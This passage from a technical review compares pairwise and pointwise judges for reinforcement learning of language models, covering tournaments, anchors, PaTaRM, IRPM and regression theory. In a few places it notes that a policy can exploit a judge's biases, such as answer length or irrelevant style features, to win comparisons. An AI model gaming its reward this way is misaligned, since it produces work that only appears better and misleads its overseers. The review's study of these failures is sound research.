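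The paper describes anchors as the more efficient option, but they took more comparisons in its experiments. Ranking eight answers within the group takes 28 calls, while comparing them with eight anchors takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, these become 224 and 512 calls. The paper still reports a shorter training time with anchors (10.6 hours, compared with 13.2 for ranking within the group). It attributes this to writing the anchors in advance, but ranking within the group needs no anchors, so the difference remains unexplained.

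The extra judging doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gains. In a test with the smaller judge, the probability reward got as many judge queries as RRC. It reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with a majority vote and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for ranking within the group. Repeating queries about one reference answer only makes that comparison more certain, whereas spreading them over several rivals shows where the answer stands among them.

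The effect of win counts seems to depend on what else is in the reward. RRC worked about equally well for α between 0.05 and 0.5, but worse above 1. If the ranking were the only reward, α would have no effect under GRPO, because the normalisation cancels it. But a policy that reasons first also earns a reward of 1 for following the required format. With α at 0.1 and eight answers, the ranking adds at most 0.7, so the worst answer in the correct format earns more than the best answer in the wrong one. A larger α reverses this, which may explain the decline better than the team's suggestion that large factors amplify noise.

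### Tournaments

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation when each answer is a long report or the record of an agent's work. Zhang and colleagues, who train agents to plan trips and to research questions online, tested four ways of ranking eight answers with fewer comparisons. In all four, the judge reads each pair in both orders, and the rewards are evenly spaced by final rank. The score is the average win rate against answers from strong commercial models on 250 travel-planning requests. It was 16.4% before reinforcement learning.

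| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each answer with one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system: pair answers with similar records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with random pairings | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding keeps strong answers from meeting in the first round, a common problem with knockout tournaments. The judge first compares the policy's most probable answer, the anchor, with each of the other seven to get a rough order. The tournament then pairs the strongest answers with the weakest. The seeded tournament used half as many comparisons as the all-pairs method and came within 0.4 points of its result, or one request in 250.

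In the main comparison with pointwise rewards, the seeded tournament reached 41.8% on travel planning, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%. On research questions, the win rates were 64.3% and 25.2%. These comparisons give the tournament an advantage because its judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge saw only the final answer. The research win rates also count only questions with a valid answer, which the pointwise policy produced for 17 of 100 questions and the tournament policy for 99. On writing tasks, which involve no tools, the tournament's lead was smaller, 80.3 to 73.6 out of 100.

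*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a random knockout several times instead of seeding it. An answer earns one point for each round it wins. In a single tournament of eight, the winner gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the other semi-finalists 1 each, and the four first-round losers 0. The corresponding advantages are 2.02, 1.07, 0.12 and −0.83. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it gets −0.83, the same as the worst answer. Adding the points from several tournaments reduces the effect of an unlucky draw.

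The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports and scored it on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise method at that point | 8 or more | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
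| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 tournaments | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Using three tournaments gave the best scores after one pass and the worst after two. If more tournaments only reduced luck, the scores should rise steadily down the table. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but they trained each model only once, so chance could also explain the pattern.

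The paper reports a 4.52-point gain over comparing all pairs, which it calls the strongest baseline. GDPO, a pointwise method that normalises the score for each criterion separately, did slightly better than all pairs, so the gain over the best baseline is 4.38 points. Both gains are for the best of ten tournament settings, including five in which the judge picks two winners from groups of four. The average score across the ten is 51.8, only 1.1 points above GDPO.

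The results are more favourable with a different language model as evaluator. After one pass, the four models trained with one to four tournaments scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. The ranking of the tournament settings also changed, with four tournaments scoring highest.

The number of judge calls predicts training time poorly. One tournament takes 7 calls and pointwise scoring takes as few as 8, but training took 60 hours with the tournament and an average of 11 hours with pointwise rewards. Comparing all pairs took 89 hours. The judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and a tournament can't start a round until the previous one has finished.

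### Reusing earlier answers

*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks a group of answers with only slightly more judge calls than pointwise scoring. For each prompt, the method keeps a list of earlier answers in order of quality. The judge reads the list with one new answer and places that answer in the order. If several new answers belong in the same place on the list, the judge ranks them against each other in one more call. The method assigns evenly spaced rewards, from −1 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. As the policy improves, the method adds some of its new answers to the list and removes old ones that no longer help separate the others.

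The paper compares this with the other ranking methods in a single set-up, with Qwen3-8B as the policy and eight answers per prompt. The score is the average over four chat and writing benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 53.1 | 31,000 |
| RRC, wins against 7 anchors | 51.6 | 219,000 |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 56.4 | 103,000 |
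| Tournament-GRPO, 3 tournaments | 56.8 | 84,000 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 |
| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 101,000 |
| RRC, ranking within the group | 57.7 | 104,000 |

The all-pairs method and RRC's ranking within the group make the same comparisons and differ only in how they convert them to rewards, yet their scores are 1.3 points apart. The top methods differ by no more than that, so the results don't establish which one is best. All of the methods that compare sampled answers beat pointwise GRPO by at least 3.3 points. Part of this lead may come from the judge's biases, since the same language model judged the answers in training and in the final evaluation. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because the code for RankBuffer and Tournament-GRPO comes from the same account.

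RRC's anchor version did worse than pointwise scoring here, although it was the best version in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. *RankBuffer* used different anchors, taken from an existing dataset of ranked answers, because the original reference model was not specified. The policy probably became too good for these anchors, since two answers that both beat all seven earn the same reward, even if one is much better.

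RankBuffer started from four answers in the same dataset, and these moved towards the bottom of its lists as training went on. Freezing the lists after the first pass through the data lowered the average score from 57.3 to 55.0. However, when the lists started with the policy's own answers, freezing them raised the score from 55.3 to 56.5, so it is unclear whether updating the lists helps.

Another test allowed ties by giving answers in the same gap the same reward instead of ranking them further. The average score fell from 57.3 to 54.3. At least for this judge, the small differences between similar answers seem to have contained more useful information than noise.

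### In developers' reports

NVIDIA has used comparisons within a group for two of its language models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it compared each answer with the next one and the last with the first, so N answers needed only N comparisons. For a group of 16, that means 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. But each answer is compared with only two others, so its reward depends heavily on which two they are.

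In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA compares every pair of sampled answers to ensure a high-quality training signal. The judge reasons about both answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them, so the reward draws on scores as well as comparisons. NVIDIA also adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, which keeps the policy from writing ever longer responses.

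*SERL* (2025), which trains a model both to write answers and to judge them, also corrects for length. The reward for an answer is its win rate over all pairs, with more credit for wins by shorter answers. The reward for a verdict depends on whether it agrees with the overall ranking of the group. This encourages the judge to be consistent, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

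## Fourth view: use comparisons only to train a judge that scores single answers

Counting wins requires several answers to each prompt and many judge calls, and a pairwise judge can't score a student's essay without another essay to compare it with. But comparisons are cheaper to collect than ratings, so Jian and colleagues at Meituan use them only to train their judge, PaTaRM, which then scores each answer separately.

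A scalar reward model does this too, but PaTaRM writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. That score is sampled text, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't adjust it directly the way it adjusts a scalar model's output. The team instead trains the judge with reinforcement learning, so the judge needs its own reward.

### How PaTaRM learns from a pair

For each comparison, the judge scores the preferred answer several times and, separately, the rejected answer several times, always on a scale from 0 to 10. A scoring run earns a reward only if it lands on the right side of the other answer's average:

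$$R(s_i^+) = \mathbb{1}[s_i^+ > \bar s^-]\, f(s_i^+ - \bar s^-), \qquad R(s_j^-) = \mathbb{1}[s_j^- < \bar s^+]\, f(\bar s^+ - s_j^-)$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and a bar marks an average. The function f turns the margin into a reward of 1.2 for margins up to 2 and 1.4 for larger ones. A run loses 0.5 if its output has the wrong format and 1 if its score is invalid.

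In the paper's example, the preferred answer averages 7.1 and the rejected one 5.2. A run that scores the preferred answer at 8.2 has a margin of 3.0 over the rejected answer's average and earns a reward of 1.4, while a run that scores it at 4.3 earns nothing. For the rejected answer, a score of 7.2 earns nothing because it is above the preferred answer's average, and a score of 4 earns 1.4.

GRPO converts these rewards into advantages. Suppose the judge scores the preferred answer four times, in the two runs above and two more with scores of 6.9 and 9.0, and GRPO normalises the rewards over these four runs. The table also shows a simpler rule that the team tested, which gives a reward of 1.3 for any score on the correct side.

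| Score | Margin | Graded reward | Advantage | Constant reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 0.58 |
| 8.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 0.58 |
| 6.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 1.3 | 0.58 |
| 4.3 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | −1.73 |

The two rules differ more once all four runs score the preferred answer higher. The constant rule gives every run the same reward, so the judge learns nothing further from the pair. The graded rule gives a negative advantage to any run with a margin below 2 as long as another run exceeds it, so it keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

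The judge scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what each range of scores means. Some criteria are fixed for each type of task, such as usefulness for chat answers, or correctness and logic for mathematical answers. The judge adds one to three criteria of its own for each answer. Peak accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with the fixed criteria alone, 81.2% with the judge's own criteria alone, and 81.4% with both. These differences are small, but accuracy declined during training when the judge used only its own criteria.

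### PaTaRM against a Bradley–Terry model

Jian and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model, Qwen3-8B. They tested both judges on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge detects subtle errors and whether style biases its scores. The figures show how often each judge gave the better answer the higher score.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs only |
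|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 78.1% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 86.3% | 70.3% | 56.2% |
| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

The Bradley–Terry model scores 2 points higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench but 8.4 points lower on RM-Bench. The pattern is the same with the larger Qwen3-14B. On the hard pairs, the Bradley–Terry model also does worse than the untrained language model, which, like PaTaRM, explains its judgment before it gives a score. Some of PaTaRM's advantage may therefore come from written reasoning rather than from how it uses comparisons.

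The comparisons do improve the judge, though. To teach it the format, the team first fine-tuned it on examples written by a larger language model. It then got only 52.7% of the hard pairs right, and reinforcement learning on comparisons raised this to 74.7%.

The team also had each judge pick the best of eight answers. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, PaTaRM's picks beat a stronger model's answers in 20.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model's picks won 14.7%, barely more than random picks (14.2%). When GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers, both judges' picks won 59.9%. Like the best-of-500 tests by Sun and colleagues, this test doesn't show whether the spacing of the scores is right.

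The team compared PaTaRM with Skywork, a public scalar reward model, for policy training. On IFEval, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.1 to 49.2 with PaTaRM and to 46.7 with Skywork. The stronger Qwen3-14B rose from 89.0 to 90.9 with PaTaRM and to 89.8 with Skywork. On InfoBench, another test of instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 66.7 to 84.3 with PaTaRM and to 78.7 with Skywork. The 78.7 must contain an error, because it is higher than the model's scores on both the easy part (77.1) and the hard part (73.6).

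PaTaRM also did well on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Qwen3-0.6B reached 78.0% on MATH-500 with PaTaRM, 76.4% with a rule-based reward and 74.2% with Skywork. But Skywork has a different base model and training data from PaTaRM, so its lower scores may have little to do with the Bradley–Terry loss. The matched Bradley–Terry model would have been a better baseline, but the team didn't train a policy with it. They didn't train one with a pairwise judge either, so these runs don't test their claim that converting pairwise verdicts into scalar rewards makes policy training less stable.

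### Noisy labels and a collapse

Two of the paper's robustness experiments test the training of the judge rather than the policy. In the first, the team swapped the preferred and rejected labels on a random share of pairs. With 10 to 20% of labels swapped, PaTaRM's best accuracy was higher than with clean labels, while the Bradley–Terry model's was lower. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise keeps the judge from relying on superficial cues. A pairwise judge also tolerated 20% swapped labels, reaching 87.2% on RewardBench after 160 steps, compared with 86.5% with clean labels.

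With half of the labels swapped, the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model and the pairwise judge fell to about 50%, which is chance. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then recovered. The recovery can't have come from the labels, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which answer is better. The team attributes it to the ranking ability that PaTaRM kept from the warm-up. This is useful in a judge, but real datasets are unlikely to be this noisy.

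In the second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training with the constant reward of 1.3, but not with the graded reward. Jian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the constant reward being the same for tiny and large margins. They say this let the judge rely on shortcuts until the gap between good and bad answers had shrunk.

### IRPM: comparing two groups of scores

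Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a pointwise judge in nearly the same way but start from the Bradley–Terry model. A judge that reasons in text gives the same answer different scores on different runs, so they redefine the preference probability as an average over runs. With G scores for each answer, the estimate is

$$\hat P(y_+ \succ y_-) = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\big(s_i^+ - s_j^-\big)$$

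The team compares each score for one answer with every score for the other, which it calls intergroup comparison. The sum over these comparisons splits into one term per run, which can serve as that run's reward.

This soft reward made training collapse. It keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, even after the judge has ranked the answers correctly, and GRPO magnifies the small differences in reward that remain. Suppose the judge gives the rejected answer 4 in every run, and gives the preferred answer 9 in one run and 10 in another. The rewards for those two runs are 0.993 and 0.998, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. The judge therefore learns to give 10 instead of 9, and its scores drift towards the ends of the scale.

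The version that worked best compares each score with the other answer's average score. It gives a reward of 1 if the score is on the correct side of that average by at least a margin δ, and −1 otherwise. The margin is 0 when annotators rated the preferred answer "better" and 1 when they rated it "much better". The team dropped weaker preferences from the data.

With δ at 0, this is PaTaRM's constant rule, because after GRPO's normalisation rewards of 1 and −1 have the same effect as 1.3 and 0. Yet Song and colleagues, who also started from Qwen3-8B, report no collapse with it. Without margins, their judge's average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench (a set of 350 difficult pairs) rose from 67.6% before training to 72.9%. Adding the margins raised this to 74.0% and made training smoother. A constant reward therefore can't be the whole reason for PaTaRM's collapse. The training data may have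 contributed, since Jian and colleagues selected pairs that another language model had judged correctly in only one to six of eight attempts.

Song and colleagues also compared three types of judge, all trained on the same 21,000 comparisons from a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
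| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

IRPM is clearly better than the Bradley–Terry model and about as good as the pairwise judge. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the same number of training samples for both, the pairwise judge was 0.9 to 1.9 points ahead in all three settings, so giving up the comparison slightly reduces accuracy.

Written reasoning matters here as well. Without it, the average of the 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge fell from 74.0% to 71.6%.

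IRPM gives both answers exactly the same score on 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight scores per answer reduces ties to 0.5% of pairs and raises the 32-billion-parameter judge's average over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. The best pairwise judge in the paper reaches 81.8%. An earlier judge, DeepSeek-GRM, also used repeated sampling. It generates several sets of principles and critiques for the answers and combines their scores by voting (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025).

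### What single scores save

The conference summary of *IRPM* notes that comparing every pair among 100 answers takes nearly 5,000 judge calls, whereas scoring each answer once takes 100. Policy training usually uses smaller groups, where the difference is smaller. For eight answers, comparing every pair takes 28 calls, the seeded tournament in *ArenaRL* takes 14, and scoring each answer once takes 8. If the judge scores each answer eight times to reach its best accuracy, scoring takes 64 calls, more than comparing every pair.

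Each call is also shorter, because the judge reads one answer instead of two. Song and colleagues timed three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter model and run on the same hardware.

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours |
| Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours |

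IRPM takes longer to train than the pairwise judge, but it saves more than that extra time during policy training. The net saving grows if developers use the same judge for several policies. The Bradley–Terry model still needs by far the least compute, so the case for using written scores instead of scalar ones depends on whether they give better judgments.

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer single scores. Judges that do well on benchmarks often improve policies less than expected, and Hu and colleagues suspect this is partly because most of these judges are pairwise. They trained a pointwise judge with only 4 billion parameters on about 5,700 comparisons. It scored 89.0% on RewardBench and 79.8% on RM-Bench, slightly better than PaTaRM with twice as many parameters.

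### Do scores mean the same for every prompt?

Training on comparisons doesn't make a score from 0 to 10 an absolute measure. If PaTaRM's scores for both answers in the example rose by 1, the run at 8.2 would be at 9.2 and the rejected answer's average would be 6.2, but the margin would still be 3.0 and the reward 1.4. IRPM's reward wouldn't change either. Both methods leave the prompt offset undetermined, just as the Bradley–Terry loss does. Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as comparable across candidate sets, but when they explain why the method works, they claim only that it ranks answers to a fixed prompt consistently.

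Anything that makes the scores comparable across prompts has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the rubric. IRPM's instructions reserve scores of 8 to 10 for nearly flawless answers, 4 to 6 for partly helpful answers with significant flaws, and below 1 for useless or harmful ones. These descriptions are the same for every prompt, and a language model can interpret them to some extent before it is trained as a judge. But the reward does not measure whether the judge follows them.

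PaTaRM's rubrics differ even between two answers to the same prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge rates a detailed answer on usefulness, simplicity and safety, and gives it 8.3. It rates a shorter answer on the same criteria plus comprehensiveness, and gives it 4.8. Leaving out the extra criterion would raise the plain average of the shorter answer's marks only from 4.75 to 5.0, but an extra criterion could decide the order when two answers are close.

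Hu and colleagues address this by having the judge write the criteria from the prompt alone, before it sees any answer. In tests with the language model Qwen3-Max, this was more accurate than writing new criteria for each answer, by 0.3 points with two answers per prompt, 1.0 points with four and 1.5 points with six. Each test used a different benchmark, so the number of answers wasn't the only difference between them. Shared criteria help only within a prompt, since the next prompt gets a new set.

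The warm-up is another possible anchor. PaTaRM's warm-up examples contain scores from Qwen2.5-72B, so the judge starts with that model's scoring scale. Jian and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred answer scored more than 2 points above the rejected one, but they had no ratings to check the level of the scores against. Reinforcement learning then lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score on RewardBench from 7.8 to 6.7 for preferred answers and from 4.5 to 2.0 for rejected ones. Scores would remain comparable across prompts if they all shifted by the same amount, but the paper reports only the overall averages.

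The limits of the scale help a little, because they restrict how far scores can shift together. If two answers score 7 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, both scores can rise by at most 3 or fall by at most 4. A Bradley–Terry model's offset has no such limit.

Neither Jian and colleagues nor Song and colleagues test how much comparability a judge gets from these sources, since their benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt. The closest evidence comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who also ran their selection test with two Claude models that rated answers one at a time. As with the scalar reward models, subtracting a baseline for each prompt made the selection worse, here by 0.10 and 0.22 points, so these ratings also carried some information across prompts.

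However, the Claude models had no advantage over scalar reward models. The answers the Claude models selected had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, while the averages for six scalar reward models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Three of those six were trained only on comparisons. Randomly selected answers would have averaged 2.83.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small scalar models on rated answers, with and without a loss term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without this term was slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% of pairs, against 75.3%), but the model with it selected answers across prompts that were rated 0.12 points higher. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when they assigned the averages to the wrong prompts. A judge can thus get better at ranking answers within a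 prompt without getting better at comparing them across prompts, and the benchmarks for PaTaRM and IRPM would not show the difference.

This matters for PPO and for developers who filter data across prompts or want to know whether a single answer is good enough to use, but not for GRPO, which cancels the offset. Jian and colleagues give the need to assess single answers as one of their main reasons for preferring a pointwise judge.

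### Judges trained on ratings

The direct way to set the level of the scores is to train on absolute ratings. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that reads two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and says which is better. The judge earns 4 points for a correct ranking. For an error of d in either helpfulness score, it loses 0.6 times a function that equals d²/2 for errors up to 1 and grows more slowly after that. It is penalized similarly for misjudging how far apart the two answers are.

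If this judge scores both answers 1 point too high, the ranking and the gap are still right, but each score incurs a 0.3-point penalty and the reward drops from 4 to 3.4. PaTaRM and IRPM would not penalise this error. The ratings also provide a training signal when the ranking does not. In 78% of groups, all of the judge's samples choose the same answer, so they all get the same ranking reward and only the penalties differ. As in Dr. GRPO, the developers centre these rewards but don't divide them by the group's standard deviation.

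*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) points out that such ratings are scarcer than preferences because annotators need more time and precise rubrics to give reliable scores. But developers may not need many of them, because the comparisons already determine the order within each prompt and the ratings only have to supply the level of the scores.

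## Whether a comparison judges quality better than a score, and what survives conversion

The second and third views assume that a judge assesses quality more accurately when it reads two answers together. The fourth assumes that a judge can learn from pairs and then judge without them. Comparing answers could therefore help in the judge's training data, in the judging itself, or in both. The evidence for these two benefits is quite different.

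### Learning from ratings or from their differences

Developers who already have a numerical rating for every answer can still choose to train on the differences between ratings. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when this leads to better decisions. Their dataset has N_x prompts with N_a rated answers each, so N = N_x N_a ratings in total. The rating of answer j to prompt i is

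$$r_{ij} = f^*(x_i, y_{ij}) + b^*(x_i) + \eta_{ij}$$

where f* is the part that depends on the answer, b* is a prompt offset of any shape, and η is noise. Raters might, for instance, give higher marks to all answers to easy questions.

The team compares two ways to fit a scorer f. Value regression fits the ratings themselves, and value difference regression fits the gaps between ratings of answers to the same prompt:

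$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratings}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(f(x_i,y_{ij}) - r_{ij}\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{differences}} = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_i \frac{1}{\binom{N_a}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\Big(\big[f(x_i,y_{ij}) - f(x_i,y_{ik})\big] - \big[r_{ij}-r_{ik}\big]\Big)^2$$

The offset appears in both r_ij and r_ik, so it cancels in the second loss.

With the first loss, an offset in ratings between prompts can make the scorer prefer worse answers. Suppose that every extra 100 words makes an answer 1 point better. An easy prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, rated 8 and 9, and a hard prompt has answers of 400 and 500 words, rated 3 and 4. The straight line that best fits these four ratings falls by 1.4 points per 100 words, so the scorer picks the worse answer to each prompt. Fitting the difference in ratings within each prompt gives the correct slope of +1 point per 100 words. The problem arises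 when the scorer can't represent the offset, whereas a more flexible scorer could learn from the text of the prompts that one is easy and the other hard.

Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error of both methods. They measure the error after subtracting each prompt's average score, because only the gaps between answers to a prompt affect which one the scorer picks. For a scorer that computes a weighted sum of d features, the bounds are, without constants and logarithms,

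$$E_{\text{ratings}} \lesssim \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_1 d}{N_x} + \frac{\varepsilon_2 d}{N_x^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}$$

$$E_{\text{differences}} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}$$

ε is the smallest mean squared error that any scorer of this kind can achieve on the true reward, including the offset. ε₁ and ε₂ describe how this error aligns with the features, and both are zero if ε is zero. The noise has variance σ², and no rating is larger than R. d_C is the number of independent ways in which answers to the same prompt differ. α₀ and α_C measure how unevenly the data cover the features and the feature differences, respectively.

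The first bound contains a term ε that doesn't shrink as N grows, so more ratings don't remove it. The second bound has no such term. A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, so the team also constructs a case with a finite list of candidate scorers in which the methods do differ. With enough prompts, fitting the ratings leads to worse choices with high probability, while fitting the differences leads to the best choices with a probability that quickly approaches 1.

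For finite lists, fitting differences also makes better use of several answers per prompt. One error term, which grows with the size of the ratings, shrinks with the number of prompts when the scorer fits ratings, but with the total number of ratings when it fits differences. With 64 answers per prompt, fitting differences makes this term 64 times smaller.

Differencing discards the information in comparisons between answers to different prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two answers each and no offset. In 495 prompts both answers have 100 words, in another 495 both have 400, and in the remaining 10 one answer has 100 words and the other 400. Only those 10 pairs contain information about the effect of length, while all 2,000 ratings do. The standard error of the slope is ten times as large with differences as with ratings. Rare but important differences of this kind make α_C large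 in the bound.

### How much each error costs

The team varied both effects in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight rated answers per prompt. Each answer is one of two types, and which type is better depends on the prompt. For each prompt, one type is rarer than the other. Regret is the true reward lost by following the scorer instead of always picking the best answer. The table shows the regret from fitting ratings minus the regret from fitting differences. Offset sizes are relative to a typical true value of 1.

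| Chance of sampling the rarer type | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

Fitting ratings is much riskier than fitting differences. When the rarer type makes up 2% of answers, only about 15% of prompts have answers of both types, but fitting differences loses just 0.004 when there is no offset. Fitting ratings loses 60 times as much when the offset is large. Fitting differences fails badly only if the rarer type never appears, because then no pair contains both types.

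Developers usually don't know how large the offsets in their data are, so the team also tried a weighted mix of the two losses. They chose the weight by how well the scorer predicted differences on held-out prompts. Whenever both types appeared in the data, the mix did about as well as the better method.

The other main experiment used real answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three public reward models rated them. The team fitted linear scorers to the language model's internal representations of the answers to 800 prompts, then used them to pick one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200. With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The experiment does not show whether offsets caused this, and preference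 datasets typically have only two answers per prompt.

In a smaller test, the team used preferences instead of numerical differences. They trained scorers on either estimated success rates or preferences derived from them, then used the scorers to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems when trained on preferences and 15 when trained on estimates. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Each figure comes from a single search run, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

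Results were also mixed in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 Atari tests, where neither predicting comparisons nor predicting scores was consistently better. Lee and colleagues cite this as a reason to investigate when pairing helps. Their theory covers single decisions, so it doesn't directly explain results from games with many steps.

The theory also doesn't account for the information lost when people judge only which answer is better, since a difference between two ratings would also show how much better it is. The offset cancels in Bradley–Terry fits as well, but whether the same trade-off holds there is an open question.

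Even so, the result is an argument for learning from pairs rather than judging in pairs. The scorer trained by value difference regression still scores one answer at a time, as a scalar reward model or PaTaRM does, so the result supports the first and fourth views at least as much as the other two.

### Judges and irrelevant features

When a judge reads two answers together, it can check one against the other, but it can also be swayed by differences that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied this with distractor features, attributes that a language-model judge favours although they don't make an answer better. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A policy could win a comparison by adding such a feature to a weak answer.

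This may be because two answers with similar content differ most visibly in style, so reading them side by side draws attention to style. A policy can learn to exploit this, as happened with answer length at MiniMax.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, though, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 has a flip rate of zero. *The Comparative Trap* instead reports accuracy on 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. These pairs are adversarial, meaning they are intended to mislead the judge.

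| How the judge evaluates | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 46.1% |
| Both answers together | 42.3% |
| Both together, with written reasoning | 29.5% |
| PrePair | 59.9% |

In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), scoring answers separately beat comparing them by 3.8 points, but that is a difference of only 12 pairs, and both methods did worse than random guessing. The effect of reasoning is much clearer. When the judge wrote about both answers before deciding, its accuracy fell by another 13 points, mostly because it dropped from 42% to 13% on one group of 134 pairs. PrePair, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them, did best by far. This suggests that reasoning about both answers at once is a bigger problem than the final comparison.

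*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work in which judges agreed better with people when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately, because each answer gave the judge a standard for the other. In that work, comparisons were more biased towards length and tone, but separate scores were easier to manipulate with adversarial answers.

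Length and tone also bias people who compare answers, which is a problem for the fourth view. If human labellers favour longer answers, a judge trained on their comparisons can learn to score longer answers higher, even though it reads only one answer at a time. The low flip rate for absolute scores may therefore not hold for pointwise judges trained on comparisons.

### When comparison is more accurate

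Comparing should work best when two outputs share most of their content and differ mainly in quality, as they do in *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). *ReinDriveGen* uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that turns rough renderings of traffic scenes into realistic video. The training required a judge of how real the vehicles look.

To rank videos without human labels, the team generated each one three times, giving the model a rendering for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Vehicles look worse when the model gets fewer renderings, so the quality order of the three versions is known. The judge learned from image crops of the same vehicle in the same frame. To keep it from relying on sharpness, the team blurred some of the better crops and sharpened some of the worse ones.

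Both judges in the comparison used the same fixed image model to extract features. The pairwise judge combines the features of two crops in both orders, which gives two numbers, s₁₂ and s₂₁, and predicts

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_{12}-s_{21}}{2}\right)$$

Swapping the two crops only changes the sign inside the brackets, so the pairwise judge can't favour a crop because of its position. The pointwise judge gives each crop a score between 0 and 1 and learns from the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairwise judge was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise judge on 91%, so comparing the crops directly removed almost half of the errors.

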